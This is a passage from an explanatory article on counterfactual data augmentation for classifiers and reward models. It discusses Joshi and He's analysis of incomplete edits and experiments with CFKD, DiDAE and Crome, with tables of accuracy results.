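|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Acting and plot | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Acting only | 0.44, 0, 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Plot only | 0, 0.49, 0 | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Even the complete edit lowers accuracy by 8 points if people who like romances also write the new reviews. The results for acting show that an incomplete edit can be worse than no edit, even when romance is useless.

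Joshi and He prove a general version of this last point, but their threshold is wrong. Let m be the sum of the squared averages of the edited features, which is 0.36 for acting and 0.64 for the plot. They set this sum to 1 for all the robust features and 1 for all the spurious ones, and assume that the spurious features are unrelated to the label at test time. They measure error as the mean squared difference between a classifier's score and the score from the fully robust classifier. The error is 1/6 without augmentation, and they conclude that incomplete edits make it larger whenever m is below about 0.767.

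The calculation in their appendix treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated. But both depend on the label, so they are correlated. With that correlation included, the error after incomplete edits is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

and the threshold is 0.5. Editing only the acting gives an error of 0.24, which is worse than 1/6. Editing only the plot gives 0.11, which is better, although the published threshold predicts the opposite. The accuracies in the "romance unrelated" column agree with the corrected figure. Joshi and He's main conclusion survives, since editing a small part of what matters can still be worse than editing nothing.

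### Testing one type of edit at a time

Joshi and He looked for the same effect in real data, starting with Kaushik and colleagues' sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it false, and so does changing "two" to "three". A classifier trained only on the first kind of edit may not learn to use the number.

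They sorted the edits by type and trained copies of the language model RoBERTa on one type at a time. A word swap replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, and a phrase swap can replace any short phrase. Each training set had 1,400 sentence pairs, half of them edited. The first row of the table is for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Trained on | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negations | Deletions |
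|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75% | 75% | 77% | 74% | 69% | 66% |
| Word swaps | 80% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Insertions | 68% | 79% | 71% | 66% | 55% | 70% |
| Phrase swaps | 77% | 76% | 75% | 71% | 67% | 70% |

They did the same with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each training set had 9,427 examples, of which 683 were edits.

| Trained on | Word swaps | Negations | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Insertions |
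|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 66% | 63% | 69% | 61% | 57% |
| Word swaps | 77% | 64% | 81% | 71% | 67% |
| Negations | 63% | 73% | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| Phrase swaps | 72% | 65% | 76% | 70% | 65% |

Models usually did best on the type of edit they had trained on, and some did worse than the ordinary model on other types. For instance, training on insertions lowered accuracy on negations from 69% to 55%, though that test had only 80 examples.

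The harm is less general than it appears in the first table. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of sentence pairs, training on word swaps and training on phrase swaps each beat training on ordinary pairs for all six types of edit. Only training on insertions still did harm, on four of the six. In the BoolQ results, only training on negations did harm. Insertions and negations are narrow edits, whereas a phrase swap can change almost anything in a sentence. This pattern fits the linear model, in which the damage depends on how much of the robust signal the edits leave out.

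Ordinary examples also protect against it. When only a tenth of the 7,000 sentence pairs were edited copies, even the model trained on insertions was at least as accurate as the ordinary model on every type of edit.

### Edits that create their own correlations

People who make small edits tend to repeat the same ones, and a repeated edit can become a new shortcut. The quickest way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is often to add "not". In the original sentence pairs, a hypothesis with a negation word was already more likely to be labeled a contradiction than given any other label. Joshi and He found that adding the edited pairs strengthened this correlation.

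The models trained on the edited data learned to associate negation words with contradiction. On pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 63% after training on ordinary pairs and 56% after training on the edited data. On a second test, which adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, accuracy was 58% after training on ordinary pairs and 50% after training on the edited data.

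When nearly all the words in a hypothesis appear in the premise, the pair is usually labeled as an implication, and the edits also strengthened this correlation. It isn't clear whether this made the models worse. Both kinds of model were less than 10% accurate on a test designed to expose reliance on word overlap, so there was little room for a decline.

Minimal edits can introduce shortcuts even though they were meant to prevent them. Workers can change a sentence's meaning only by changing its words, and if many workers choose the same words, those words predict the label. Generated images can create a similar shortcut when whether an image is synthetic predicts its label.

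### Who decides the label

Every constructed input in a training set needs a label, and some are much easier to label than others. An image of a cow pasted onto a beach is still labelled "cow". Other inputs need an expert to label them, but not a judgement call. For example, large ovarian follicles are usually at a later stage of growth than small ones, but biologists define the stage by the layers of cells around the egg. An expert would therefore label a large follicle with a single flat layer as early-stage, however unusual it looks.

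The label of a smiling face marked "SAD" depends on what the classifier is for, and the engineer has to apply that decision to both mismatched combinations of face and text. If the engineer adds only smiling faces marked "SAD", labelled "happy", this rules out the text rule and the "and" rule, but the "or" rule still fits every label. To rule out the "or" rule, the engineer also has to add unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY", labelled "sad".

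Some inputs have no correct label. For example, an edit might produce a review that praises the acting as strongly as it condemns the plot. Labeling it "positive" or "negative" would teach the classifier an arbitrary preference for one topic over the other. The engineer can instead leave the review out or train the classifier to give each label a probability of one half.

A rewritten text used for training needs its true label, which may differ from the classifier's answer. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to rewrite a text so that the model's own answer about it changes. The paper distinguishes this from counterfactual augmentation, which needs edits that change the true label. If one misleading word makes a model reclassify a sentence about sport as one about health, the rewrite is evidence about how the model classifies, but training on it with the label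 "health" would reinforce the mistake. Even changing the model's answer is difficult. For a small Gemma model that sorted sentences by topic in seven languages, 62% of rewrites changed its answer before this training and 68% after.

### Searching for edits and asking a teacher

If nobody knows which features are confounded, a program can search for edits that flip the classifier's answer, and a teacher can judge the results. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) call their version counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to other signals.

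For the smile classifier that learned to rely on bold watermarks, CFKD works as follows:

1. The program edits a photograph of an unsmiling face until the classifier answers "smiling". It might do this by making the watermark bolder.
2. The teacher compares the two pictures and judges whether the person is now smiling.
3. If not, the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label, "not smiling".
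4. The engineer retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

Later versions of the method discard the picture if the edit added a smile. Delzer and Bender explain that such pictures usually belong to combinations that are already common, so adding them would worsen the imbalance.

The teacher also helps decide when to stop. CFKD uses the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of category, rather than accuracy, which is misleading when the validation images are confounded. This share should rise as the classifier learns to rely on the right feature.

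Bender and colleagues compared several teachers that accepted or rejected edits to pictures of squares with confounded backgrounds. One was a human, another was an oracle classifier trained on data without the correlation, and a third checked whether the edit fell inside the part of the image that mattered. All three improved the classifier being trained, the oracle most. A fourth teacher accepted and rejected edits at random, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

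The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. The random teacher is a poor control because it added wrong labels, which would do harm in any case. Ordinary augmentation, in which a diffusion model alters images without regard to the classifier's weaknesses, is a better control. With a stronger correlation, ordinary augmentation raised accuracy on the squares from 51% to 55%, whereas CFKD raised it to 95%.

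CFKD worked on the squares and on the watermarked faces even when the correlation was perfect. The competing methods either can't run then or don't help, because they need examples of the missing combinations. But most of the experiments used the oracle, which had learned from those same combinations. If no such examples exist, only a person can be the teacher, and the researchers tested a human teacher only on the squares, where the correlation was imperfect and anyone could see the answer.

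### How it compares with other methods

In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods for fixing a classifier that has learned a shortcut. DFR and Group DRO give more weight to the rare combinations. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the unwanted feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC trains the network not to respond to it.

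Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, 98% of the images in each category had that category's usual confounding feature. In the asymmetric versions, only one category was imbalanced. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of category and confounding feature.

| Dataset | Before | Best of the other four | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
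| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiles with watermark, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiles with watermark, asymmetric | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair and gender, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair and gender, asymmetric | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumour tissue and hospital, symmetric | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
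| Tumour tissue and hospital, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicle stage and size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD was the best method in six of the nine tests and second in two more. It failed on the asymmetric tissue images, where average accuracy didn't change and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42% to 36%.

This isn't an independent check, because both authors also worked on the CFKD paper, and the CFKD scores are identical in the five tests the two papers share. The comparison methods changed, however. On the follicles, CFKD led the best comparison method by 4 points in the earlier paper and by 1 point here.

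The set-up also suits CFKD. The other methods were given the true confounding feature of each image, but in most of the tests they had only eight training images and two validation images of each rare combination, which made it very hard to choose their settings reliably. CFKD had the oracle as its teacher, and the oracle had learned from balanced data. DFR is supposed to use images that the classifier hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training images, most of which the classifier already classified correctly. CFKD's advantage is probably real when data is this scarce and a reliable teacher is available, but it could be much smaller otherwise.

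The study also included an attempt to identify the confounding features automatically by grouping the classifier's heatmaps. This worked well for the squares but failed completely for blond hair and gender, where the images tended to group by background colour instead. CFKD doesn't need this step, which is a considerable practical advantage.

### One verdict for many images

A human teacher can't judge thousands of pictures, and the search behind CFKD takes most of a minute per picture. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) addresses both problems with a method called DiDAE.

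DiDAE uses a large pretrained image network to turn a picture into a list of numbers, and a dictionary of directions in the space of those numbers. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognisable feature. To edit a picture, DiDAE moves its numbers along one direction, as far as the most extreme value found in a set of real images, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture. Because DiDAE doesn't run a search, it made about 48 pictures of squares a second, roughly 2,400 times as many as the earlier method.

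All the edits along one direction should change the same feature, so the teacher can look at a few examples and give one verdict for the whole direction. On the squares, retraining with these verdicts removed 80% of the remaining error, compared with 79% when the teacher judged every picture. On blond hair and gender, it removed only 21%, compared with 33%, because the directions were less distinct and each verdict applied to some pictures it didn't fit.

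DiDAE can also look for shortcuts that nobody has suggested. It lists the directions that seem to affect a classifier, makes the edited pictures, and counts how often both the intended feature and the classifier's answer actually change. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, one direction seemed to flip the answer for 309 pictures, but this check confirmed only 4 of the flips. The direction for water jets, which the researchers had deliberately confounded with fireboats, had 92 confirmed flips and ranked first.

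DiDAE found that a classifier for freight cars and passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs was relying on railway tracks. After one round of retraining, average accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This improvement is less impressive than the discovery, because the original classifier was wrong about only one of the 28 freight cars photographed with tracks, and correcting that one picture would by itself raise the average by 0.9 points.

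The labels in this example are questionable too. The edits along the "tracks" direction often removed the car, leaving an empty track that the classifier identified as a freight car. Once the teacher has marked the direction as spurious, each edited picture keeps the label of its original. Some of the added pictures may therefore have been labelled "passenger car" although they showed no car of either kind.

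Bender and colleagues also tried removing the unwanted direction from the pretrained network's output and retraining a simple classifier on the result. This cut the remaining error on the squares by 53%, compared with 85% when they trained the same classifier on edited pictures. They suggest that the network represents a feature in several overlapping ways, so removing one direction leaves others for the classifier to use, while training on edited pictures teaches it to ignore the feature in every form.

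### Edited answers for reward models

Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, so they can learn to reward any property that good answers tend to have, such as length or tidy formatting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) presents Crome, a method designed to prevent this without listing the unwanted properties in advance.

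A language model first lists the qualities a good answer to the question should have, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The direction of the edit determines the label, so an answer with a new factual error is labeled worse than the original.

These pairs have the weakness that affects most rewriting. An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, and the label would then reward length as well. Crome therefore shows the reward model the same two answers again under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the reward model should give them equal scores. If Δ is the difference between the scores, the training penalty for a tie is

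−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ turns the difference into a probability. The penalty is smallest when Δ is zero. A reward model that favours the longer answer whatever the question pays this penalty every time.

The tie label is a design decision and not always an obvious one. Many people would prefer a refusal to an answer that explains how to hurt somebody, even if the question were about gardening.

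Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The comparison method, RRM, also adds pairs that mix answers from different questions, but it doesn't use targeted edits. The table covers reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly.

| | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
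| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The average also rose for two other base models and for reward models that score each answer separately, but in several of these cases Crome scored 1 to 3 points lower than RRM on ordinary or difficult chat. On a separate test that rewords answers without changing their meaning, the Gemma-2-9B model did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording, although it had never trained on them.

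Ties seem important, since a version trained only on the improved and worsened answers was less robust than every version that also included some kind of tie. With a weaker rewriter, Gemma-3-27B, the average was 85.2%, a smaller gain. So Crome doesn't depend on one powerful rewriter, but the quality of the rewriting probably matters.

### When augmentation helps

Counterfactual augmentation is most useful under perfect confounding, where even an imperfect set of edits may be better than none. In the review example, editing only the comments on acting gave 73% accuracy, which is poor but better than the 50% from unedited data when romance predicts the wrong label.

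When the ordinary data already contains some exceptions, collecting more of it can work better than editing examples. Joshi and He trained models on sentence pairs and tested them on pairs from a different, more varied collection. The edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the same number of ordinary pairs worked better, probably because new ordinary pairs keep adding new kinds of differences between sentences, while workers repeat the same few edits. On the yes-or-no questions, adding more edited data worsened performance on a different question set.

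Adding new types of edit helps more than adding more edits of the same type. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400, accuracy on the new collection rose as they included more types of edit. They cite earlier research that found edited questions worthwhile only if they were much cheaper to produce than new ones, and another study in which the two cost about the same. Language models have since made rewriting far cheaper, which strengthens the case for it if the rewrites are good enough.

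A better pretrained model may benefit less from the edits. Trained on the full set of edited sentence pairs, BERT scored 60.2% on the new collection, about the same as with ordinary pairs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the edited pairs and 73.8% with ordinary ones. Both models are old, and two results can't establish a trend, but edits that cover only a few robust features can do more harm to a model that already uses many of them.

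Training on poorly edited images can lower a classifier's accuracy. When Bender and colleagues replaced CFKD's search for counterfactual images with three older methods, accuracy on the tissue images stayed at 55% with one and fell to 51% and 48% with the others. CFKD's own search raised it to 79%. The teacher was equally good in every case, but it could only judge the images it received, and the older methods' images didn't isolate the features the classifier was using.

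An engineer who tests only on the kind of edit used in training can easily miss such failures. The model trained on insertions was 79% accurate on new insertions but 55% on negations. Testing on a few dozen real off-diagonal examples, or on edits someone else made with a different method, would show much more reliably whether the classifier has learned the intended feature or only the editor's habits.
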